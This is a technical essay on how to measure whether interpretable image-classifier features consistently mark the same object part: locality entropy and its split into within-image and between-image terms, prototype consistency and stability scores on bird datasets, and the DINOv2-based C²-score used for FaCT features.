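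Qi and colleagues suggested in the preprint that earlier layers might allow lower values. In the 2021 journal version, they report that they attached explanation networks to convolutional layers and lost too much faithfulness. Class scores usually range from 0 to 50, and the average error on test images was 0.17 for the original x-features, 3.95 at the last convolutional stage and 10.88 at the first.

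The second experiment used ten kinds of room, such as kitchens and bedrooms, with object labels from ADE20K. These labels outline whole objects, so Qi and colleagues could add up the heat inside each outline without dividing the image into cells. With 173 object categories, the highest possible score is 5.15, compared with 2.77 in the first experiment. The x-features scored 2.72 and the class heatmap 2.76, or about 15.2 and 15.8 objects. This difference is too small to conclude much about either method. The networks without reconstruction or with full reconstruction scored slightly worse than the class heatmap.

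Qi and colleagues nevertheless thought individual x-features looked regular. In kitchens, one x-feature always marked lamps. In bedrooms, one always marked the bed and another marked rectangles, such as the corners of picture and window frames. Locality penalises the rectangle feature for covering several kinds of object, even though its content may be the same everywhere. The journal version keeps the preprint's locality figures but warns that they are only for comparing methods, because the absolute number of parts doesn't indicate how good an explanation is.

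### Separating spread from movement

Locality averages the images before it calculates the entropy, and the averaging erases the difference between a feature that spreads and one that moves. Two invented features make this clear. (The example and the calculation that follows are a new analysis, not part of the work of Qi and colleagues.)

Feature A puts half its heat on the head and half on the wing in every image. Feature B puts all its heat on the head in half the images and all of it on the wing in the rest. Averaged over the images, the head and wing have shares of 0.5 each for both features, so both have a locality of ln 2, or 0.693. Yet A is as consistent as a feature can be, and B is the kind a consistency test should catch.

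The remedy is to calculate the entropy of each image before averaging. Let qₘ be the shares in image m, with qₘₚ for part p, and let q̄ be the average of these shares over M images. Then

H(q̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(qₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σₚ qₘₚ ln(qₘₚ / q̄ₚ).

The first term is the average entropy within a single image. It measures spread, the number of parts that the feature covers at once. The second, between-image term is the rest of locality and is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the only part of locality that measures inconsistency, which it does by measuring how far the shares in individual images lie from the average shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the heat is divided among the parts in the same way in every image.

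| Feature | Locality | Within images | Between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half head, half wing in every image | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B: all head in half the images, all wing in the rest | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B with blurred heatmaps: three quarters on one part, one quarter on the other | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0.131 |

Because the two terms add up, their exponentials multiply. The 7.2 parts of the average x-feature could therefore mean that it covers the same 7.2 parts in every image, that it covers one part at a time but varies among about seven across images, or that it covers 3.6 parts at a time in two equally common arrangements that don't overlap. The published averages are compatible with all three. To find out which is true, a tester needs the shares for each image, which anyone calculating locality has already produced.

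After the weighting by distance, the amounts in different images no longer add up to the same total, so images whose heat lies close to the labelled points count for more in the published average. The two terms still add up exactly to the published locality if each image keeps the weight it has in that average. Dividing each image's amounts by their own total first is simpler and treats all images equally, but the sum may then differ slightly from the published value.

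*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* compares locality with the inception score, a common measure for networks that generate images, but the between-image term resembles that score more closely. The inception score is calculated by measuring how far a classifier's class probabilities for each generated image lie from the average probabilities, then raising e to the power of the mean of these measurements. The between-image term is calculated the same way, with parts in place of classes. A high inception score is better because it means that the images are varied and each is easy to recognise, whereas a low between-image term is better when testing a feature.

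The last row of the table shows how coarse heatmaps can make a feature look more consistent than it is. Feature B still switches between head and wing, but blur puts a quarter of the heat on the other part each time, which lowers the between-image term from 0.693 to 0.131. A low value from blurry heatmaps is therefore weak evidence of consistency. Features can be compared only if their heatmaps come from the same method at the same resolution.

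Small samples also lower the term. With a single image it is always zero. For feature B, two randomly chosen images show the same part half the time, so the term averages 0.35 instead of 0.693. With ten images it averages 0.64, which is close enough for most purposes. But ten is at the upper end of what the bird dataset leaves for testing after Qi and colleagues have trained their networks, and a feature with more than B's two positions would need more images.

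A rare subgroup has a modest effect on the term even if the feature fails on it completely. In the preprint's downy woodpecker example, the wandering x-feature marks stripes on the head and body of females. If we assume for simplicity that all the heat is on the head in males and on the body in females, the between-image term is 0.325 with nine males and one female, compared with 0.693 with equal numbers of each. Reporting each image's contribution helps the tester find the subgroup. The single female accounts for 0.230 of the 0.325, so her image would come first when sorted by contribution, and the tester could see what changed.

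### Are seven parts too many?

Reviewers of *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* criticized locality more than the team's other automatic measures. The paper reports that some doubted that the classifier relies on small regions. Others asked why an x-feature should cover seven of a bird's 15 parts, which seemed too many for what is meant to be a single concept.

The first doubt is reasonable. The golden feathers of a European goldfinch cover much of the bird, so a feature that responds to them should cover many parts, and it could do so in every photograph. A high count would then reflect the size of what the feature detects. The split helps with this because a tester can use the within-image term to describe the feature and the between-image term to test consistency.

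The Oregon team answers the second objection by arguing that the labels inflate the count. Six of the 15 points lie on the head, which is so small that a smooth heatmap easily spills from one point to the others. A quick calculation supports this. If a feature covers exactly the head and its heat falls evenly on the six points, its locality is ln 6, or 1.79. If 10% of the heat leaks onto one neighbouring part, the locality rises to 1.94, which is about seven parts and close to the published average. A feature that anyone would call "head" can therefore score about as badly as the typical x-feature. This argument doesn't apply to features on the tail or the belly, where the points are further apart. It also has little effect on the ranking of the methods, because the class heatmap is scored on the same crowded points.

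Crowded points can also make a feature appear to move more than it does. If the heat peaks at the beak in one photograph and at the forehead in the next, the between-image term rises as much as if the feature had moved from the beak to the tail, because entropy doesn't account for the distance between parts. Merging the six head points into one part first solves this, and leaves 11 cells with a maximum entropy of 2.40. Merging can never increase either term, so merging enough parts will make any feature look consistent. It is therefore best to decide which parts to merge before seeing the results.

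Left and right labels cause a similar problem. The dataset has separate points for the left and right wing, and photographs taken from the side often show only one. A feature that always marks the visible wing will fall on "left wing" in some images and "right wing" in others. With equal numbers of each, its between-image term is 0.693, the same as for the invented feature B. Merging the two wings, and likewise the two legs, is sensible unless the side of the bird matters for the classification, which it rarely would.

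The team's second explanation is that each label is a single point. The boundary between the cells for the wing and the tail lies halfway between their two points, wherever the wing ends. When a bird spreads its wings, the points and boundaries move, and a patch of feathers can fall in a different cell. If one part is hidden, its area goes to the neighbouring cells. A feature that follows the same feathers in every photograph would then appear to move. This error is harder to correct than the crowding because it depends on the pose. A partial check is to calculate the between-image term separately for birds in similar poses. If the term falls sharply within each pose, the cells may be the cause, although a feature that really changes with the pose would produce the same result.

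The third problem is that labels can be at the wrong level, which mainly affects the rooms. When an x-feature marks a bed, the label underneath may be "bed", "blanket", "comforter", "cushion", "pillow" or "sheet". About 15 of the 173 categories are for things found on a bed. The feature then seems to cover many objects, and to move if one bed has a blanket and the next has only sheets. The boundary between objects and parts isn't fixed either. MIT CSAIL, which publishes ADE20K, explains that a thing of one class can be an independent object in one place and part of another object elsewhere.

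Careless labelling doesn't seem to be the main cause. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of datasets, reports a check in which ADE20K's creators labelled some images again after six months. The second label matched the first for 82.4% of the pixels. The median error was 0.3% from naming objects differently and 4.8% from outlining them differently. These are medians, so a minority of images may still contain many naming errors. The names in a typical image are consistent, but they don't match the level of the features.

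Mistakes in the species labels bring the wrong birds into the test. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015) reports that bird experts found at least 4% of the class labels wrong in popular datasets, including CUB-200-2011. At that rate, a random set of ten photographs contains at least one wrong species about a third of the time. If a perfectly consistent feature falls on a different part of that one bird, its between-image term rises from 0 to 0.325, as it did for the single female woodpecker. A tester should confirm the species in the images that contribute most to this term before concluding that the feature is inconsistent.

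Caltech also warns that the collection shares some photographs with ImageNet, the large dataset on which many classifiers are first trained. A classifier may therefore have already been trained on photographs that a tester held out. This overlap probably affects the classifier's accuracy more than where a feature's heat falls, but it weakens any claim about photographs that are new to the network.

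The Oregon team looked for better labels in another dataset, PASCAL-Parts, but found its parts too coarse. The team would like a dataset that labels the part at every pixel and arranges the parts in a hierarchy, so that a tester could choose the level that suits the feature. For example, "pillow" and "blanket" could count as "bed" for one feature and as separate things for another. The tester would still have to justify the choice, because using the broadest level would hide real movement, while using the finest would count every shift from pillow to blanket as a failure.

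## Scoring whether a feature returns to the same part

Locality combines how widely a feature's heat spreads with how much it moves between images. The consistency score that Huang and colleagues proposed for prototype networks measures how often the highest point of each heatmap lands near the same labelled part, ignoring the spread. The calculation needs only heatmaps and part annotations, so it also works for x-features and channels.

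### From a peak to a verdict

Huang and colleagues enlarge a prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the pixel with the highest similarity. The box covers about a tenth of a photograph that is 224 by 224 pixels. They then record which of the 15 labelled bird parts lie inside the box. They repeat this for every test image of the prototype's class and calculate, for each part, the fraction of images in which the box contains it.

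If oⱼᵢ(x) is the 0 or 1 for prototype j and part i in image x, and the class has N test images, the rate is

aⱼᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ oⱼᵢ(x).

A prototype is consistent if its highest rate is at least 0.8. The consistency score of a network with M prototypes is the percentage that pass:

S = (100/M) × (number of prototypes j with maxᵢ aⱼᵢ ≥ 0.8).

Huang and colleagues illustrate the rule with two prototypes for the Yellow-billed Cuckoo. One lands on the head almost every time and has a highest rate of 0.97. The other wanders between the wing, the belly and the feet. (The paper gives its highest rate as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another, and it fails either way.)

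Only one part has to reach 0.8, so the other contents of the box can change freely. A prototype can also miss that part in one image out of five and still pass. For example, if at least 80% of the test photographs of downy woodpeckers show males, a prototype that finds the red spot on every male can pass even if it misses every female.

Hidden parts cause the opposite error because they have no location, so the formula as written counts the image as a miss. As with locality, this penalises a prototype that always marks the visible wing, unless the tester merges the left and right labels or another labelled point, such as the back, falls in the box often enough. A more general fix is to divide by the number of images in which the part is visible, but this can leave very few images for some parts.

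The companion stability score uses the same boxes. Huang and colleagues add random noise to each test image (with a standard deviation of 0.2), draw the box again, and check whether it contains exactly the same parts as before. The score is the percentage of images in which the parts stay the same, averaged over all prototypes. They report that noise calculated to disturb the prototype's activations gave results that agreed with those for random noise. The rule is strict on the head, where a small shift of the box can lose one of several parts. It is lenient in the background, because a box that contains no labelled part before or after the noise counts as stable.

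### Scores of prototype networks

The main comparison covers five existing networks on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. Huang and colleagues built each network on five backbones, the convolutional networks that supply the grid of activations. The table shows averages over the backbones, calculated from the published figures, along with the range of the consistency scores. Deformable ProtoPNet is a variant whose prototypes consist of several pieces that can shift relative to one another.

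| Network | Consistency (range) | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.9 (10.0–21.5) | 23.6 | 71.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.2 (15.1–31.6) | 57.6 | 79.1% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7 (32.4–48.5) | 59.0 | 80.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6 (39.9–61.4) | 60.1 | 81.4% |
| TesNet | 54.8 (46.8–63.1) | 63.4 | 83.3% |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 51.5 (44.6–56.3) | 61.9 | 83.0% |
| with score aggregation | 62.5 (50.4–70.0) | 65.4 | 84.1% |
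| with score aggregation and feature alignment | 65.9 (56.5–72.0) | 69.2 | 84.7% |

About three quarters of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test, although each is meant to stand for one part. Huang and colleagues conclude that a few hand-picked example images are poor evidence of interpretability, which seems right. ProtoPNet's score also doubles between the worst backbone and the best, so comparing two networks on different backbones is a poor way to judge their designs.

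The last three rows are the researchers' own networks. Their score aggregation module deals with conflicts like the one over the almost identical wings of the Chipping Sparrow and the Field Sparrow. It computes each class's score as a weighted average of the activations of that class's prototypes, so a prototype affects only the score of its own class. With the module added to the ResNet34 backbone, the average number of similar prototypes in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5, as one would expect if prototypes of related species no longer had to avoid the parts those species share.

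The shallow-deep feature alignment module addresses the large receptive fields of cells near the end of a network. Cells in early layers depend on small areas of the image and so keep their link to a place. The module calculates the similarity between every pair of cells, once in an early layer (sᵢⱼ) and once in the last layer (dᵢⱼ), and training penalises the differences:

(1/Z²) Σᵢⱼ max(|dᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ| − 0.1, 0),

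where Z is the number of cells. Differences below 0.1 cost nothing. On ResNet34, the agreement between the two sets of similarities rose from 12.4% to 70.8%.

Score aggregation added 11.0 points of consistency on average, and alignment added another 3.4. But about two thirds of the total improvement, 27.3 points, came from revisions made to ProtoPNet before either module was added: a similarity measure borrowed from TesNet, a penalty that keeps the prototypes of a class different from one another, and some changed settings.

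It is also unclear how much the alignment module improves the features themselves. The box comes from an upsampled heatmap, which may mark the wrong pixels. Alignment ties each cell more closely to its place in the image, so some of the gain may come from better heatmaps of the same features. Running the masking check before and after adding the module would help separate the two explanations.

### Consistency and accuracy

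Huang and colleagues report that more accurate networks generally have higher consistency scores. They also find that ProtoPNet classifies a species better when more of its prototypes for that species are consistent, and that its consistency score rises during training. They argue that a network which compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another is bound to make mistakes.

The argument is plausible, but their own results include an exception. ProtoTree's accuracy rises to 82.2% with a backbone first trained on iNaturalist's wildlife photographs, and to 87.2% when five such models vote together, but its consistency is 16.4 for the single model and 16.8 for the five. One of the researchers' own networks has almost the same accuracy as the five, 87.1%, with a consistency of 56.9. The rise during training is also weak evidence, since many properties of a network change as it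 learns.

*OPAL* (2026), which presents a new prototype network, supports treating accuracy and consistency as separate. It reports that removing two of the network's mechanisms barely changed accuracy but markedly lowered both consistency and stability. The full network scored 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability on the bird photographs, second best on both measures among the networks compared. About half of its prototypes still fail the consistency test, three years after Huang and colleagues' comparison.

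*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) also reports a consistency score, but it isn't comparable to the scores in the table above. It is the cosine similarity between two images' lists of concept activations, calculated within a class and between classes. ProtoPNet gets 51.5 within classes on the bird dataset, roughly twice its average in the table, but this score doesn't depend on where in the image the activations came from. Two images could score high by activating the same concepts equally strongly on entirely different parts.

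### Luck near the threshold

The usual split of CUB-200-2011 leaves about 30 test images per class. Suppose a prototype's box would contain the beak in exactly 80% of all photographs of its species. In a random sample of 30 photographs, its rate has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073,

so a rate of 0.73 or 0.87 would be unremarkable. The prototype needs 24 hits to pass and gets them 61% of the time. A different set of 30 photographs could easily reverse the verdict.

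Prototypes some way from the threshold are safer. One with a true rate of 0.9 passes 97% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.7 passes 16% of the time. (The calculations here and in the discussion of boxes below are new, not published results.)

Taking the highest of 15 rates biases the test towards passing. A single part with a true rate of 0.75 reaches the threshold in 35% of samples. With two such parts and independent hits, at least one would reach it in 57% of samples. Parts inside the same box tend to be hit together, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favours prototypes that cover several labelled points.

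Much of the luck in individual prototypes' results averages out over a whole network. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each bird species. If their results were independent, a score near 50 would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the ten prototypes of a species always passed or failed together, because they share the same photographs, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Either way, the 30-point gap between ProtoPNet and TesNet is much too large to be luck. TesNet's 0.4-point lead over the revised ProtoPNet on ResNet34 could easily be luck.

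Anyone using a particular prototype should therefore look at its rate and the number of images, and treat the verdict as a rough summary. This applies even more to x-features, because Qi and colleagues had only 8 to 10 photographs per species left for testing, which gives a standard error of 0.13 to 0.14 at a true rate of 0.8.

### Box size and the crowded head

Enlarging the box never excludes a labelled point that was already inside it, so every rate stays the same or rises. A box as large as the photograph would make any prototype consistent if at least one part is visible in 80% of the images. The score is meaningful only for a stated box size, and moderate changes in that size affect it greatly.

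A hypothetical prototype responds to the base of the tail, but its peak lands slightly off the labelled point in each image. The horizontal and vertical errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 25 pixels.

| Side of the box | Chance that the point is inside | Chance of passing with 30 images |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels | 59% | 1% |
| 72 pixels | 72% | 23% |
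| 90 pixels | 86% | 89% |

The prototype is the same in all three rows, but increasing the side of the box from 72 to 90 pixels turns a likely failure into a likely pass. A tester should calculate the score for several box sizes and check whether the ranking of the networks stays the same. The box should also scale with the image resolution, since 72 pixels cover less of a bird in a higher-resolution image.

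The six points crowded together on the head make it easier for features there to pass the consistency score, though they penalise the same features under locality. A box on the head contains several points, and only one has to reach the threshold. If the head is 36 pixels across, a box centred anywhere on it covers the whole head, so a prototype could land on the beak in half the images and on the back of the head in the rest, and still pass easily. A prototype that moved the same distance along the tail, which has only one point, might fail.

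Testers should therefore record which part reached the threshold and report separate scores for the head, body, wings and tail. If nearly all the consistent prototypes are on the head, the result may reflect the spacing of the labels as much as the quality of the prototypes.

### What an uninformative peak would score

The table compares trained networks with one another. A reader also needs to know how a peak would score if it carried no information about the bird's parts. Three such baselines are easy to calculate from the annotations alone.

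A random peak anywhere in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has at most a 10% chance of landing in a given part's box. The probability of 24 hits in 30 is then practically zero, and so is the score, which makes this baseline too easy to beat. If the random peak always falls on the bird, the result depends on the bird's size. For a part in the middle of the bird, the peak lands in the box 31% of the time if the bird fills an area of 150 by 110 pixels. If the bird fills 80 by 80 pixels, the peak lands in the box 81% of the time, just above the threshold.

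A peak that is always in the centre of the photograph is a harder baseline, because photographers tend to put the bird there. All the prototypes of a species would share the same box, so they would pass or fail together. They would pass if some part, such as the back or the breast, usually stayed close enough to the centre. If the part's position followed the normal distribution from the previous example, its standard deviation could be at most about 22 pixels, or a tenth of the width of the photograph. Cropping the photographs to the bird, a common step in training these networks, probably makes a pass more likely.

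The third baseline is a peak that always lies on the head. It would score close to 100 because it does return to the same part. But a network could reach the same score by learning ten copies of a general head detector for each species, and its explanations would be nearly worthless. The consistency score doesn't measure variety, so it should appear beside the number of different parts that a class's prototypes cover.

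A score of 60 is impressive if the central peak scores 5, but much less so if it scores 50. Both scores should come from the same images, labels and box.

### Prototypes taken from a finished classifier

The networks described so far learn their prototypes during training. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) extracts them from a classifier that is already trained. Such a classifier has one weight vector v per class. To score a class, it multiplies every cell of the grid by that class's v and averages the results.

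For each class, Tan and colleagues apply matrix factorisation to the activations of its images, much as CRAFT does, to get a few starting prototypes. They scale these so that their sum is as close as possible to v. There is always a remainder, because a few vectors can't reproduce one with hundreds of numbers. They divide it among the prototypes in the way that changes the prototypes' heatmaps least. The prototypes then add up to v exactly, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

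With three prototypes per class, the method's consistency scores on the same five backbones ranged from 49.7 to 65.2 and averaged 59.4. Its stability averaged 75.2. The method was more consistent than the revised ProtoPNet on every backbone. Tan and colleagues call this the fair comparison because that network lacks the two special modules. The version with both modules is more consistent on all five backbones, though less stable on four.

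The result is impressive for a method that doesn't retrain the classifier, and it suggests that an ordinary classifier already contains features about as consistent as those of a good prototype network. However, three prototypes per class is an easier target than ten. In the examples shown, the three correspond to the head, belly and wing, which are large and nearly always visible. Tan and colleagues do report, though, that their advantage grew with more prototypes.

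Dividing the remainder in proportion to the scaling factors gave much lower consistency and stability than the careful division. With five or ten prototypes, the careful division improved on the starting prototypes.

### Exact outlines on synthetic birds

A fixed box around the peak only roughly matches the outline of a part. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) instead use FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with exact outlines for five parts: beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. They multiply a prototype's map by the prototype's contribution to the class score, and record a part as present if the result exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside the part's outline. They then apply the formula of Huang and colleagues. Because some networks share prototypes between classes, they repeat the calculation for every class and average the results.

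The choice between boxes and maps can also change other scores. When *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) replaced ProtoPNet's boxes with similarity maps, ProtoPNet's score on a test of whether explanations identify the important parts rose from 0.24 to 0.73.

Turbé and colleagues tested four networks. PIP-Net uses very few prototypes per prediction, ST-ProtoPNet is a successor of ProtoPNet, and ProtoViT is based on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. ProtoFM, the researchers' own design, adds a small trainable part to a large vision model that stays fixed. The last column shows target sensitivity, which measures whether an explanation reflects the parts known to distinguish the classes.

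| Network | Consistency | Stability | Prototypes per prediction | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.00 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.99 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.99 | 20 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.98 | 504 | 0.92 |

PIP-Net's prototypes return to the same part every time but don't identify the parts that distinguish one class from another. ProtoViT shows nearly the opposite pattern. The consistency score alone is therefore not enough to judge either network, and stability scores barely differ among the four networks.

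The new rule also has weaknesses. A prototype whose map covers the whole bird exceeds 0.1 inside every outline in every image, so it gets a perfect score without representing any particular part. A prototype with a very small contribution may never exceed 0.1, in which case it fails no matter which part its map highlights. Small contributions might explain some of ProtoViT's score of zero, since the model spreads each prediction over about 504 prototypes. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Turbé and colleagues observed its prototypes moving between parts. Dividing each map by its own maximum before applying the threshold would fix the problem with small contributions, but not the one with maps that cover the whole bird.

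Synthetic birds may also be easier than real ones. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that object-part consistency was generally low on the real bird photographs in CUB-200-2011, with PIP-Net only slightly better than the rest. A prototype could seem coherent in one photograph but correspond to several concepts across the test set.

The FunnyBirds experiments add to the evidence that consistency can fall without accuracy falling. Training ProtoFM without the term that aligns its prototypes with the fixed vision model lowered consistency from 0.65 to 0.37, while accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%.

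### The share of the most frequent part

A simpler measure drops the threshold and reports the share of images in which a feature marks its most frequent part. Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) applied it to groups of channels in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They divided many images into patches, noted which patch of each image activated a channel most, and grouped the channels whose most activating patches were in the same places. They call each group, which is one explanation factor, a concept.

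For a classifier of cats and dogs, they took five concepts from each of two networks and drew heatmaps for ten images per concept. They used both LIME, a common method that measures the importance of image segments, and their own method, which covers smaller and smaller patches of the image. Twelve people labelled the animal part in each of the 200 heatmaps. On the network VGG16, each concept's most frequent label had a share of 0.3 to 0.5 with LIME and 0.4 to 0.7 with the new method. For one concept, the share of "muzzle" rose from 0.4 to 0.7 although the concept's channels were the same.

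The heatmap method can therefore change how consistent a feature appears. No concept reached 0.8 with either method. The figures for individual concepts are rough, because with ten images a share of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.14.

Rodrigues and colleagues then tried an automatic version on photographs of warblers and sparrows from CUB-200-2011. For each concept, they took the 100 images that activated it most, found the centre of the highlighted region in each, and assigned that centre to the nearest labelled part. They counted centres outside the box around the bird as background. With their own heatmaps on VGG16, 25% of the centres were background, and the two most frequent parts together accounted for 21% of the images.

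This is close to what chance would produce. If the other 75 centres fell at random on 15 equally likely parts, the two most frequent parts would receive about 17 of them. The parts are not equally likely in practice, which would raise the chance figure. Using only the top images should also have made the concepts look more consistent. The concepts may still have some regular content, but the part labels provide almost no evidence of it.

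Turbé and colleagues found much higher shares in a user study of ProtoFM on the same dataset. For each of 77 prototypes, they drew 50 random images from those in which the prototype contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images belonged to its most common category, and 17 prototypes reached 100%. Random images make this a better sample than the top 100, but people chose the categories by looking at the images instead of using a fixed list of bird parts. One prototype responded to humans in 82% of its images, and another to printed text such as signatures. Both would fail a test based on the 15 bird labels, which don't include hands or signatures.

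## Measuring agreement without labelled parts

Part labels also did not cover some of the features that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found in FaCT, their classifier with a built-in sparse autoencoder. They therefore devised the C²-score, which measures consistency using a second neural network instead of part labels.

### What part labels miss

FaCT classifies ImageNet photographs, and the closest set of part labels is PartImageNet, which outlines object parts in some of ImageNet's classes. Some of FaCT's features respond to things PartImageNet doesn't outline, such as ships' masts, grass, helmets and floral dresses. Others respond to smaller parts than the labels outline, such as the blaze on a dog's face or a minivan's windows.

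Many features aren't object parts. FaCT has features for bright yellow, upward curves, fur, bathroom tiles and shorelines. A fur feature could peak on the back of one dog and on the leg of the next, and it would probably fail Huang and colleagues' test even though it responded to fur both times. FaCT's classes also share features, so a feature for animals' eyes is active on many species. To test it with labels, someone would have to outline the eyes in all those species and give them the same name.

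### From a heatmap to a vector

The second network is DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. It produces a vector for each patch of an image, and patches that show similar things tend to get similar vectors. Other researchers had already used these vectors to match corresponding points on different objects. Because the patches are coarse, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add LoftUp, a tool that increases the resolution so that every pixel has its own vector.

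The heatmap then decides which pixels count. Its values are scaled so that the shares hₚ of all pixels p add up to 1, and the vector for image I is the weighted average

z(I) = Σₚ hₚ(I) dₚ(I),

where dₚ(I) is DINOv2's vector for pixel p. If all the heat lies on a wheel, z(I) describes the wheel and ignores the rest of the photograph.

The next step compares these vectors between images by cosine similarity:

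consistency = Σ s(I) s(J) cos(z(I), z(J)), summed over all pairs of different images I and J.

Here s(I) is the feature's activation in image I divided by its total activation over all the images, so pairs in which the feature is strongly active count most. The C²-score of a set of features is their average consistency minus the consistency of random heatmaps.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues calculate the score from the test images in which a feature is most active. They take the top 5% of the images in which it is active at all, or the top ten if that is more. If a feature is active in fewer than ten images, they use all of them, and they discard features active in fewer than five. Like any selection of top images, this one can hide a second meaning that the feature has at lower activations.

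### Why the score subtracts random heatmaps

Some explanation methods, such as CRAFT, find separate features for each class. A CRAFT feature for school buses is tested only on photographs of school buses, where even two randomly chosen regions are likely to show something similar. Because a FaCT feature is tested on photographs of any class, CRAFT's features would look more consistent without a correction, merely because their images are more alike.

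This effect is large. The researchers gave every test image a random heatmap and calculated the consistency of this imaginary feature. It was 0.0005 across all ImageNet classes together, but averaged 0.4008 within single classes, with a standard deviation of 0.1166 between classes. Subtracting the matching random-heatmap figure from a method's score removes the advantage that class-specific methods start with.

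However, the correction doesn't account for features from a shared list that respond to only one class. (This point and the remedy are a new analysis, not part of the FaCT paper.) For example, FaCT has a feature for junco beaks and another for ping-pong balls. Each feature's top images come mostly from one class, so random heatmaps on those images would score about 0.40, but the baseline for a shared list is 0.0005. A single-class feature with completely random heatmaps would therefore keep nearly all of that 0.40 after the correction. This is slightly more than the 0.37 that FaCT's features average in one of the published comparisons.

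That doesn't mean that FaCT's heatmaps are random. Its features for helmets and muzzles get high scores although several classes share them. But the score doesn't show how much of an average comes from similar images and how much from heatmaps that mark the same thing. A baseline for each feature would separate the two. The tester keeps the feature's own images and activations, replaces only the heatmaps with random ones, and subtracts the resulting score from the original. Reporting how the feature's activation is spread over the classes also helps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this with an entropy that is 0 for a feature confined to one class and about 6.9 for one spread evenly over all 1,000.

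### Results

The main comparison is between FaCT's autoencoder features and the plain channels of the network FaCT is built on. The layers are grouped into four blocks.

| Network, layer and images | Plain channels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block, ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, third block, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, third block, CUB birds | 0.24 | 0.37 |
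| ResNet-34, last block, CUB birds | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The autoencoder features are more consistent in every row. Accuracy fell by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on the birds. Because both columns describe the same layer of the same network, the gain must come from how the autoencoder recombines the channels, or from its features responding to fewer classes. Without a per-feature baseline, the second possibility can't be ruled out.

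Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report higher scores for FaCT than for CRAFT or for channels explained by concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues. These comparisons are harder to interpret because both of the other methods ran on a standard network and each has its own kind of heatmap. CRAFT's heatmaps are upsampled, for example, while FaCT's divide the activation exactly among the pixels. A difference in score may therefore come from the features, the network or the heatmaps.

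### Agreement with labels and with people

The appendix of the FaCT paper argues that DINOv2 is a better basis for judging consistency than human part labels. Its evidence is three ImageNet photographs, for which it shows DINOv2's vectors, reduced to a few colours, beside the PartImageNet outlines. Grass, a helmet and a minivan's windows have their own colours but no outlines, so DINOv2 distinguishes some things that the labels omit. The three examples don't establish how often this happens or whether DINOv2 matches the labels on parts that people did outline, and both should be known before DINOv2 replaces the labels.

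The evidence from people is better. In a study with 38 volunteers, each question showed the ten images that activated a feature most, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent they found it. The questions covered 200 FaCT features and 60 plain channels of DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Each FaCT feature appeared in two versions, with and without heatmaps, and no participant saw both. The study divided the 460 questions among ten groups, so each person answered 46.

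The researchers then compared each participant's ranking of the late-layer features with the ranking by consistency score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was positive for all 38 participants. It was above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20.

These correlations are strong for individual participants, who each rated only about 23 late-layer items. But if the rankings included the plain channels, which participants rated far lower than FaCT's features, some of the agreement may reflect that difference. The question was also about a "single, human-understandable concept", which isn't quite the same as consistency. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the study to compare features, and that a study designed to test the score could reveal more.

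The two versions of the questions also showed how much people need the heatmaps. Adding heatmaps raised the average rating of features that had scored 2.5 or less without them, by about half a point in the early layer. A feature for upward curves gained 2.5 points, because ten photographs that all contain a curve somewhere look unrelated until someone marks the curve.

### A heatmap that covers two things

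Averaging the vectors within a heatmap hides what went into the average. Suppose a feature puts half its heat on a wheel and half on the sky in every image. Its vector is then the same mixture each time, and the cosine similarity between any two images is 1. The score is as high as for a feature that marks only wheels. (The calculations in the rest of this discussion, and those on rare features, are new and not published results.)

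The table extends the example. We assume that there are many images with equal activations and that all DINOv2 vectors have length 1. We also assume that the vectors are the same for all instances of a thing and unrelated for different things.

| Where the heat falls | Average cosine | Squared length of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| All on the wheel in every image | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half on the wheel, half on the sky in every image | 1.00 | 0.50 |
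| All on the wheel in half the images, all on the sky in the rest | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a quarter of the heat blurred onto the other | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 60% on the sky, 40% on a different object each time | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The second and third rows correspond to features A and B, the invented pair that locality couldn't distinguish. The C²-score does distinguish them, which is an advantage. It also correctly rates the half-and-half feature as consistent, since that feature picks out the same combination in every image. But a high score doesn't prove that a feature stands for one thing.

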